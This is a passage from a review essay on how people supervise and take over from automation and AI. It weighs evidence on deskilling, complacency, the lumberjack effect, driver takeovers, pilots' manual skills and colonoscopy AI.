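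In that model, skill matters because it makes everyday work better. In Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), *Managing the Human Fallback*, it also matters because the AI sometimes fails and the worker has to do the task alone. The firm chooses how much of the work to route through the worker. More involvement lowers output today, since the AI is better at the ordinary task, but builds skill for later. If the AI fails with probability $\pi$, the worker's skill holds steady when their involvement is

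$$
h = \frac{\gamma}{\phi\pi + \gamma},
$$

where $\gamma$ is the rate at which skill erodes and $\phi$ the rate at which people learn. In one of their examples, $\gamma$ is 0.3 and $\phi$ is 0.5. If the AI fails 45% of the time, the worker needs to be involved in 57% of the work. If it fails 10% of the time, they need 86%, and at 1% they need 98%, by which point the firm would hardly be automating anything.

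Singh and colleagues show that, for a single employer, the firm's incentives move in the opposite direction. A firm that expects fewer failures has less reason to pay for a skilled worker as backup, so it never increases the worker's involvement and usually cuts it. Competition for staff can change this, because workers may prefer jobs that build their skills. Greater AI reliability can then raise or lower the worker's involvement.

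The formula for $h$ is close to a proof of the "final irony", but it assumes that people learn best from a machine that mostly works and sometimes fails. In Singh and colleagues' general version, if people learned just as well alongside a machine that never failed, the required involvement would be $\gamma/(\phi+\gamma)$, or 37.5% in this example, however reliable the AI became. The result therefore depends heavily on whether people learn from reviewing a good machine's work, which needs to be tested experimentally. The model also assumes that workers who already match the AI keep their skill without practice, which excludes many of the experts a firm would most want as exception handlers.

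*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) assumes that skill drifts towards a default level when people delegate. It describes its skill equation as a modelling choice, not an empirical claim about how people learn. All these models rest on such choices. They show that Bainbridge's argument is coherent and that firms could knowingly let skills decline, but not that skills decline at any particular speed.

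### Fewer failures, until conditions change

Suppose skills do decline. It doesn't follow that more cases will go wrong, as an invented example can show.

An office receives 10,000 cases a week, of which 200 are exceptions. The machine flags 90% of the exceptions and wrongly flags 3% of the other cases. People see 474 cases, of which 180 are real exceptions, and the other 20 exceptions pass unseen. If people get 10% of those 180 wrong and handle the wrongly flagged cases correctly, 38 cases fail, 18 that people saw and 20 that they didn't.

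Then the AI improves until only 20 cases a week are exceptions. With the same flagging rates, people see 317 cases, of which 18 are real exceptions. Suppose they are now so out of practice that they get half of those 18 wrong. Even so, only 11 cases fail. Then conditions change, perhaps because of a new kind of fraud, and 200 exceptions a week return before anyone has recovered their skill.

| | Exceptions | Cases people see | Real exceptions among these | Exceptions unseen | Human error | Failures |
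| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original AI, practised staff | 200 | 474 | 180 | 20 | 10% | 38 |
| Better AI, deskilled staff | 20 | 317 | 18 | 2 | 50% | 11 |
| Conditions change, staff still deskilled | 200 | 474 | 180 | 20 | 50% | 110 |

Deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of use, can therefore occur even when there are fewer failures overall. With the better AI, it adds about seven failures in an ordinary week, since practised staff would have let about four cases fail instead of 11. In a week after the change, it adds 72. Almost all the danger comes from the change, so an office that looks only at its average failure rate could see good figures for years.

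Whether the office should accept the new arrangement depends on how often conditions change and how long people take to relearn. With these numbers, it produces fewer total failures than the old one as long as fewer than about 27% of weeks are bad. Many businesses would accept that risk, and for ordinary insurance claims they would probably be right. The arrangement looks much worse if failures can kill people, or if 110 failures at once do more harm than the same number spread over ten weeks.

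*The Capability Transfer* (2026), a model of how firms lose expertise as they adopt AI, finds that neither output nor wage savings can distinguish a firm that is losing its skills from one that is keeping them. The model uses the staff's remaining skill to calculate how long rebuilding would take, so someone has to assess that skill directly. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) hypothesizes that an individual's loss of skill can similarly stay partly hidden while tasks are familiar and become apparent when conditions change.

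Even the error rate on escalated cases can be misleading. In the example, the whole rise from 10% to 50% is due to deskilling, but in Ide and Talamàs's hierarchy the same rise can also occur because the remaining problems are harder. If that were the cause here, the staff would handle the returning exceptions as well as before, and 38 would fail instead of 110. To find out which cause applies, the office would have to test its staff on the old kind of exception.

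The example also assumes, generously, that the machine still flags 90% of the exceptions after conditions change. Real AI systems may not recognise unfamiliar cases this well. If the machine flagged only half of the exceptions, 150 cases would fail with deskilled staff and 110 with practised staff. Keeping people in practice would still help, but most of the failures would be unflagged cases that no person saw.

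### When exceptions arrive together

A change in conditions can also overwhelm people who have lost no skill. Suppose 3,000 machines each send one request for help an hour, and each request takes a person one minute. That makes 3,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 50 people busy. If an event then affects all the machines, such as the blackout that stalled Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco, and each machine sends a request every five minutes, handling the requests takes 600 people.

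The company would have hired slightly more than 50 people anyway, because requests bunch up by chance. If requests arrive independently, 65 people would be enough about 98% of the time. But 65 people can answer only 65 requests a minute, and 600 are now coming in. After five minutes, about 2,700 of the 3,000 machines would be waiting, and the last in the queue would wait another 41 minutes, which is far too long for a car stopped at a junction.

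Requests that arrive in groups can cause trouble even if they don't become more frequent. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied this problem for centres that support driverless cars remotely. In one design, a car approaching something uncertain simulates several possible futures and sends each to a different person, so every request creates a batch of tasks. They concluded that remote centres would still be substantially more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car.

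But batches make it much harder to choose the number of staff. Suppose the original 3,000 requests an hour arrive in groups of 50, at random times but averaging one group a minute. The average workload is still 50 people. About a quarter of the time, however, two or more groups will arrive within the same minute, and the work will need at least 100 people. A staff of 65, which fell short about 2% of the time with independent requests, would now fall short at least a quarter of the time.

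The average workload is therefore a poor guide to how many exception handlers a company needs if a single cause can affect many of its machines. Copies of the same AI model are likely to have this problem, because a situation that one copy can't handle will probably be too hard for the others. The company could hire all 600 people in advance, but on a normal day each would have about five minutes of work an hour and would need some other way to stay in practice.

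## Laboratory experiments on monitoring and taking over

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display goes back to the psychologist Norman Mackworth. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. Mackworth sat volunteers in front of a plain dial whose pointer moved one small step every second. A dozen times each half-hour, the pointer moved a double step, and the volunteer had to press a key. In the two-hour test, volunteers missed about one double step in six in the first half-hour and one in four in the second, and their performance changed little after that.

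Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's volunteers still caught more than 70% of the signals at the end, so the decrement was smaller than Bainbridge's wording suggests. But their signals came every two or three minutes on average, while someone watching a reliable system may wait weeks for one.

A falling detection rate can mean that people perceive fewer signals, or only that they become more reluctant to report doubtful ones. Psychologists still disagree about which explanation is right. *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al* (Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues, 2017) replied to a paper that had questioned the evidence for the first. The answer matters to employers because they could reduce reluctance by rewarding people for reporting doubtful signals, but couldn't improve their perception that way.

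### Complacency

Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, who had only one task and no machine to rely on, people who supervise automation usually have other work and have seen the automation get things right many times. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how these conditions affect monitoring.

Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. Its reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer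 of its failures than people whose routine had changing reliability.

When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. The failures were evidently visible, so people with three tasks probably missed them because they were attending to something else.

This is limited evidence for giving monitors nothing else to do, because the sessions were short and the automation failed often. Mackworth's volunteers got worse even though they had only one task. An employer who pays someone only to watch also gives up much of what the automation saves.

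Automation complacency means checking a reliable machine less than its risk of failure warrants, so missing failures doesn't prove complacency. Experiments often show how much people miss without establishing how much they should have checked. Suppose an AI system settles 100 insurance claims a day and gets one wrong, and a proper check takes five minutes per claim. Checking every claim would take more than an eight-hour day and find one error. A handler who skips most of the checks is using their time sensibly if that error costs €50, but is complacent if it costs €50,000.

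Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, concludes that complacency affects both experts and novices when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. The review also covers automation bias, which leads people to miss problems that a decision aid doesn't mention, or to follow its advice when it is wrong. It finds this bias in experts and teams too, and concludes that training and instructions can't prevent it. An employer who relies on an on-screen warning or a second reviewer may therefore find that neither is enough. Experts may still be less susceptible than novices, but the finding doesn't establish how much less.

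### Losing track of the process

A person who notices that the automation has failed still needs situation awareness, meaning current knowledge of what the process is doing and will do next. Researchers often measure it by freezing a simulation and asking participants questions, such as how high an aircraft is or whether a valve is open.

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris asked people to make navigation decisions for a car journey, with an expert system whose role ranged from none to making every decision. When the system failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than people who had made the decisions themselves, and they had understood less of the situation. These effects were smaller at intermediate levels of automation.

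The experiment illustrates Bainbridge's point about current knowledge on a small scale. The participants had no time to lose a skill, so long-term deskilling can't explain the result. Endsley and Kiris's findings also encouraged the idea that designers should aim for a medium level of automation, which would provide much of the benefit while keeping people involved.

### The lumberjack effect

According to a hypothesis called the lumberjack effect, more automation improves normal performance but worsens human performance when the automation fails. If this is true, designers face a trade-off. The name compares automation to trees, which fall harder the taller they are. The engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens explains the analogy in a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021).

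Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested the hypothesis in a 2014 meta-analysis, which they later defended in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. An experiment might compare a system that only gathered information with one that also interpreted it, or a system that suggested an action with one that carried it out. The researchers ranked the systems within each experiment from least to most automated, and ranked how well people did with each.

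To compare the two rankings they used a statistic called Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of systems and counts how often the more automated one has the better result ($C$) and how often it has the worse one ($D$). Without ties,

$$
\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.
$$

Tau is 1 if more automation always goes with better performance, −1 if it always goes with worse performance, and 0 if there is no overall tendency. For example, four systems make six pairs, and if performance is better with the more automated system in two pairs and worse in four, tau is (2 − 4)/6, or about −0.33. The researchers found an average close to this for people who had to take over after the automation broke down.

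| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Better with more automation | Little or no difference | Worse with more automation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Manual performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.337 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The benefit in routine work is fairly consistent, but the harm is less so. In four of the nine experiments on breakdowns, people with more automation did no worse afterwards, and in one of those they did better. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, neither negative average would have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

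Tau measures how consistently one ranking follows another, not the size of the effect. A tau of −0.337 could come from a half-second delay or a disaster. Because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, the researchers had to treat two systems as tied unless the original experiment had found a statistically significant difference between them. Most of the experiments were small, so some of the zeros may be real effects that went undetected.

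The measure of situation awareness was also broad. It included both direct questions about the state of the system and mistakes such as following wrong advice. Counting mistakes as evidence of low awareness makes it harder to show that low awareness causes mistakes.

The most useful finding for designers came from six of the experiments, in which systems ranged from helping people analyse information to helping them choose or carry out an action. In these experiments, average tau rose to 0.68 in routine work and fell to −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers suggested that people stay better informed if they have to choose the action themselves, because people remember what they have produced better than what they have read. On this view, software that only summarises a claim file would keep the handler better informed than software that also proposes a payment.

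The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is much thinner than a tau of −0.90 suggests. Only two of those six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown. Members of the same research group ran both, and some of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The researchers also chose this comparison after seeing the main results, which makes a chance finding more likely.

The meta-analysis also cast doubt on the advice to aim for a medium level of automation. It found no level below which automation brought benefits without drawbacks, and recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if a takeover might matter.

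### Eight nuclear crews

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at the other four in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* and found little sign of a trade-off.

| Participants | Routine performance with more automation | Manual performance after a breakdown | Situation awareness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military personnel routing simulated drones | Worse | Not measured | No difference |
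| Military personnel scheduling several drones | No difference | Not measured | No difference |
| Air traffic controllers | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Airline pilots | Better | Not measured | Not measured |

Three of the four experiments did not measure what happened when people had to work by hand again, so they aren't evidence for or against the central claim. The drone experiments were also very small, with six participants in one and three per level of automation in the other. At that point, nobody had good evidence about professionals in realistic conditions.

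In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) ran an experiment with eight licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. Each crew worked under all four degrees of automation, in which a computerised procedure system did from none to most of the work in a test procedure.

The scenario began with a test of the plant's pressure relief system, which took about 30 minutes. One relief valve stuck open. The automation couldn't go on to its next step, and the crew was supposed to close a separate valve to block the leak. Then another fault in the plant brought the relief system back into use, as did a later automatic shutdown of the reactor. Each time, the crew had to deal with the stuck valve again while other problems accumulated.

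The degree of automation did not significantly affect how well or how quickly the crews coped. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test because the valve had failed, not the procedure system. A more automated system that is still working might well help people manage a fault elsewhere. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine work and failures. They also thought, with reason, that eight crews might be too few. If two of the eight crews failed with little automation and four with a lot, the difference could easily be due to chance.

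They also objected to the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various measurements had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues also thought the crews' own ratings of the automation deserved more weight. The crews reported feeling more out of touch as the automation did more.

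In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and still found no significant effect on response time or task performance. They calculated that the larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect. That figure assumes an effect of a certain size, so the analysis makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a small one. They also pointed out that the meta-analysis had itself included indirect measures of situation awareness.

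The argument resumed in 2024, when a journal published 15 commentaries on the two researchers' proposal for classifying automation failures. One critic accepted that a stuck valve was a realistic failure, which weakens the first objection from Wickens and colleagues. But the critic added that after the first stuck valve, the next three could hardly have surprised the crews. The critic also argued that the lumberjack effect makes failures more likely but not certain, so a few negative results can't refute it.

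Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews hadn't simply learned the answer, because they still differed widely in whether and when they thought of closing the second valve. The researchers had also assigned the scenarios at random. As for probability, they held that the hypothesis is a general prediction about the effects of automation, and that its supporters should either demonstrate it in realistic settings or revise it.

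The objection about the valve matters less for exception handlers than for the lumberjack effect. Someone who takes over because the automation can't solve a problem is handling an exception, even if the automation is working properly. The nuclear experiment is therefore relevant, and mildly encouraging. But the automation stopped when it couldn't continue, so it did more or less "fail obviously", as Bainbridge wanted systems to do. The experiment can't show how the crews would have coped if the procedure system had carried out the wrong step without any sign of a problem.

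Another nuclear study found a different effect on situation awareness. Tao (2021) tested computerised emergency procedures and found that a high level of automation led to good performance and reduced mental workload, but also reduced situation awareness. The two results may differ because the tasks and measures differed, and neither is strong enough evidence to dismiss the other.

*Novices as models of expert operators*, based on research at a test facility of the US nuclear regulator, concluded that student novices can stand in for experts when the aim is to identify safety concerns related to workload. Students are less suitable for studying takeovers. An experiment with them could understate the harm from automation because they have no expert skill to lose, or overstate it because they can't fall back on years of knowledge about how the plant behaves.

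### Failures on a schedule

The 2024 exchange did produce some agreement, mainly that the failures in most experiments are too uniform. Researchers usually make the automation fail at random, a fixed number of times, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when to expect a failure. Experienced operators can often anticipate failures, because real automation tends to fail in particular conditions, such as bad weather or an unusual combination of settings. In this respect, experiments probably make people look worse at supervising automation than they are.

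In another respect, these experiments probably make people look better at monitoring than they would be at work. To collect enough data in an afternoon, researchers have to stage failures far more often than a good system produces them. A participant who has seen three failures since lunch has much more reason to keep checking than a claims handler who hasn't seen one since last year.

Experimenters could instead stage a single failure per person, late in the session. This is more realistic but requires more participants, because each provides only one useful observation.

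Most of the failures in these experiments are also of a few kinds. In 2024, Kanaan and Donmez used Jamieson and Skraaning's categories to classify the failures in experiments on automated driving. In most, the car's automation entered a mode that the driver didn't expect, or signalled the driver to take over. Only two studies staged a "systemic" failure, a category that includes automation working as intended in a situation it wasn't designed for. An AI system that handles an exception as if it were routine fails in this way, so laboratory experiments have rarely tested the kind of failure that matters most for the proposal that people handle AI's exceptions.

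### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Driving experiments have come closer to reproducing single, unexpected failures. Many cars now offer partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to step in. The driver is a monitor, as defined in the first section. Under conditional automation, a higher level, the driver may stop watching but must take over when the car signals.

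*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes while following another car. That car then changed lanes and revealed an obstacle, either a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation didn't avoid. Of the 76 drivers in this situation, 21 (28%) crashed, and all 21 were looking at the obstacle.

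Some drivers received reminders to supervise, which kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some also received explicit instructions about the system's limitations and their own responsibility. Neither the reminders nor the instructions prevented the crashes. The researchers concluded that the drivers who crashed hadn't understood they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

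The crashes add something to Bainbridge's account because loss of skill can't explain them. Drivers don't forget how to brake in half an hour, and these drivers hadn't looked away either. A company could therefore test its staff's skills, track their gaze and find nothing wrong, yet the staff might still wait for the machine to act. Similarly, a claims handler may see that an invoice looks odd but assume that the software has already accounted for it.

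Researchers used the same obstacle to test a car that alerted drivers to take over before the conflict, and this time nobody crashed. All of the drivers responded, even though they had experienced automation that didn't need their supervision. The comparison suggests that escalation works better than monitoring, at least when the machine detects the problem early enough for the driver to respond.

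How much time people need depends on the task. In a simulator study by Louw et al. (2016), groups of drivers looked at different things before they had to attend to a developing hazard. The differences in where they looked disappeared within a second, and the groups were equally likely to crash. But drivers who crashed in the first critical event had looked around more erratically as they approached it than those who didn't. People can look in the right place almost at once, but they need longer to understand what they are seeing. Louw et al. recommended directing drivers' attention to a hazard at least six seconds before a possible crash.

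Drivers who do respond tend to respond late. In another simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers of a partially automated car began to react to hazards significantly later than manual drivers, and had less time left to avoid a collision. Most manual drivers acted before a hazard had fully developed, so automation seems to have made drivers worse at anticipating hazards.

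Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and others published a meta-analysis of takeover times in 129 studies in 2019. People took over faster in urgent situations, and more slowly if they were holding a device or looking at something unrelated to driving. They were also faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. This suggests that training could help, but experiments with repeated takeovers will make people seem quicker than they would be the first time, and the first time may be the only one that matters. Average takeover time is also a poor guide to safety, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash.

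### What happens after the first hour

In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants to compare partially automated driving with driving by hand. About half of the studies took place on real roads. The pooled results showed no overall difference in mental workload, so supervising the car seems to have taken about as much effort as driving it.

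Drivers did look away from the road more with automation. The difference was about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign that selective publication had exaggerated it. The evidence on side tasks, such as using a phone, was weaker. Drivers in simulators did many more of them with automation, but this result came from only three groups of participants. On real roads the difference was small and not statistically significant. People may be more careful when a mistake could hurt them, so simulator results on distraction may not carry over to the road.

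These studies could also understate the problem, because people have good reason to behave well when they are being watched and the automation is unfamiliar. According to Vasta and Biondi, a researcher was in the car in all but one of the on-road experiments on workload. Most drives lasted between a few minutes and a few hours, and many of the drivers had never used such a system before.

Some studies suggest that behaviour changes with experience. In one, only drivers already familiar with partial automation did more side tasks when it was on. In another, ten drivers used the system for four weeks and handled their phones more with automation on, but only in the second part of the period. That sample was very small, and a larger study with a year of data gave mixed results. Still, complacency took about 20 minutes to appear in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, and it may still have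 been growing when the session ended.

Even the year-long driving studies mainly recorded where drivers looked and what else they did. They didn't test whether the drivers had become worse at driving by hand, and a 30-minute session is too short to show this. To find out whether skills fade, researchers have to test people who have worked with automation for years.

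## Tests of skill in working pilots and doctors

Airline pilots are good subjects for such tests because they learn to fly by hand, then spend most of their careers supervising an autopilot, and airlines already examine them in realistic simulators. In 2014 a team led by Stephen Casner, a psychologist at NASA, published an unusually detailed study of what pilots can still do without automation. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) summarises the study for the aviation industry.

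Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines took part. They averaged 17,844 flight hours, mostly in aircraft with a flight computer. Each flew a simulator with a copilot who worked for the researchers, carried out routine requests and offered no advice. The researchers removed different parts of the automation to test how well the pilots flew by hand, navigated and dealt with faulty instruments.

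### Flying well and getting lost

A 747 pilot who turns off the autopilot usually still has the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Only two of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with both off. Even so, on the approach to the runway without either aid, the pilots held all 48 assigned altitudes and 45 of 48 assigned speeds. The few who strayed from the radio beams that lead to the runway noticed quickly and broke off the landing.

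They did worse in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing. In one of the two manual conditions they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds, against two of 32 in the other. (The published table puts the worse result in the condition without the flight director, while the text puts it in the condition with it.)

The pilots did much worse on the navigation test. The flight computer normally follows the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map. Without it, the pilots had to steer by radio beacons and work out where they were and what came next. All 16 had trained in this, but none still practised it.

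All but one of the 16 pilots tuned the beacon correctly, and all but one reached it, so they still knew how to use the equipment. But four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud, and then failed to descend to it. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach. Seven misplaced the point at which a pilot who can't see the runway must give up the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

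For the last test, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns crews of instrument failures, then introduced three faults.

| False reading | Pilots who remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot's own altimeter | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Pilot's own heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
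| Every airspeed indicator | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 flew on until the stall warning |

A stall warning means the wings are close to losing lift. Half of the pilots had no more than two warnings before they resolved the problem, but the others had between four and 13. Fourteen pilots responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, as they should, but only five added power.

The heading result may be more worrying than the airspeed result, although the airspeed result sounds the most alarming, partly because false airspeed readings also set off the Air France 447 accident. Seven of the 16 pilots didn't find the cause of the heading fault, even though the cockpit had a correct instrument. The airspeed test was the hardest, because every airspeed indicator was wrong, so comparing them couldn't reveal the fault, and the alert that might have helped was off. Even so, 15 pilots eventually worked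 out what had happened.

Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better than the rest. Casner's team suggested that this training may cover only a few familiar failures. If so, the result supports Bainbridge's advice to teach general strategies.

### Wandering minds

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task, about the flight more generally, or about something else. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the flight computer on and 5% of the time with it off.

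Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and got more stall warnings (0.76). Casner's team thought pilots who stop following the flight while the computer navigates may lose the ability to navigate without it. On this view, people who mentally follow what a machine is doing get some practice from monitoring it.

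That would help anyone designing a monitor's job, but the evidence for it is weak. Some pilots may always have been less attentive and worse at navigating. The sample was also so small that the true correlation for navigation could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.8.

A more basic limitation is that Casner's team didn't test any pilots who were unused to automation, and the team had no scores from earlier in the tested pilots' careers. The study found that very experienced pilots were bad at navigating without the computer. Given their training, they had probably been better once, but the study can't show this.

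### Less practice, less precision

In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a manual approach, and the long-haul pilots flew it less precisely than the short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flight experience or time since flight school did. These results seem at first to contradict the finding about hand flying.

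In an earlier study by the same group, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (2014), Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had more than four times as many flight hours, but had averaged only 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, against 16.6 for the first officers. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded the limits pilots must stay within to keep their licences. On a combined measure of error, the captains strayed more than twice as far from the ideal path.

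The captains and first officers in that comparison differed in several ways at once. The captains were 20 years older on average and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy. Their latest simulator sessions had concentrated on decisions, while the first officers' sessions had reportedly included manual flying. The 2016 study included captains and first officers from both fleets, so it could separate the effects of rank and fleet, and it found that fleet was the strongest predictor.

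*Flying the Needles* claims in its subtitle that automation erodes flying skills, but the comparison doesn't establish this. In the 2014 study, both groups flew Airbus aircraft with very similar automated cockpits. Long-haul pilots make few landings mainly because their flights are long, and they would make just as few without an autopilot. The results are good evidence that lack of practice is associated with lower precision. Automation is one cause of lack of practice, but these studies didn't vary the level of automation.

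According to Haslbeck and colleagues, an experiment by Veillette found in 1995 that airline pilots used to automation strayed significantly further from the ideal flight path than pilots who weren't. This is closer to the comparison that Casner's study lacked, but the two groups may well have differed in other ways, since Veillette presumably didn't decide who flew which aircraft.

Much of the apparent conflict over hand flying comes from differences in how researchers measured it. Casner's team counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an altitude or letting a guidance needle reach the end of its scale. Haslbeck's group measured how closely pilots followed the ideal path, and its pass mark allowed the needle to move only one dot. A pilot could therefore become noticeably less smooth without making any error that Casner's team would count. Casner's team described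 the lapses it saw as "rustiness", which matched what Ebbatson and colleagues had reported in 2010. Ebbatson had also found in 2009 that flying in the last few weeks mattered more for manual performance than total career hours.

A much older experiment helps explain why navigation suffered more. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, stopped them from flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots had kept their hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, surprisingly well. But they had become significantly worse at cognitive tasks such as remembering the steps of a procedure, picturing the aircraft's position, doing mental arithmetic and recognising abnormal situations. US rules make a similar distinction. A pilot can fly alone in clear weather after almost two years without practice, but loses the right to fly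 on instruments after six months.

The 1971 experiment is better evidence than Casner's on this point. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, but none navigated by beacons, so their hand-eye skills may have looked more durable partly because the pilots practiced them more. Mengelkoch's pilots stopped using both kinds of skill for the same length of time. But they had only recently learned to fly on instruments, and skills used for 20 years may fade more slowly.

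Bainbridge was therefore only partly right about manual skill. She expected an expert who no longer practised to control a process like a novice, but most of the pilots Casner tested did not fly like novices. Her warning about rarely used knowledge looks better supported.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Doctors offer a more direct test, because some started using AI only recently and their hospitals had already recorded how well they worked without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

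Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial in which the software was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. This drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be chance.

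But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, even though the researchers left out the first 100 at each centre. Busier doctors may have inspected each patient less carefully, and the study had no data on how long inspections took. The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex didn't remove the fall in detection.

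The results with AI switched on are another reason for caution. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it, but both rates were below the 28.4% they had achieved before AI was introduced. If dependence on AI were the only change, one would expect doctors using it to do at least as well as before. Something else, such as workload or a different mix of patients, could have reduced detection both with and without AI. Alternatively, doctors could have searched less carefully all the time, with AI making up only part of the difference.

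The fall was also very uneven. The five women among the 19 doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. Groups that start with unusually high figures often fall back by chance, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged that this might explain the larger drops at the two centres that had started highest. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change, but there were so few that the study could have missed a substantial decline.

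Even if AI caused the fall, lack of practice is an odd explanation, because the doctors did only 18% fewer examinations without AI than in the previous three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That is closer to complacency than to deskilling as this field usually defines it, and it might be much easier to reverse.

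In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed another reading, "skill reallocation". Doctors who rely on AI to spot growths might spend less effort on scanning each image and more on exposing every part of the bowel. This would do no harm as long as the hospital preserved the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The study didn't measure whether this shift occurred. In reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

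### Two studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

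| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the AI. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish study's best estimate was a 31% fall, but its margin of error included much smaller falls.

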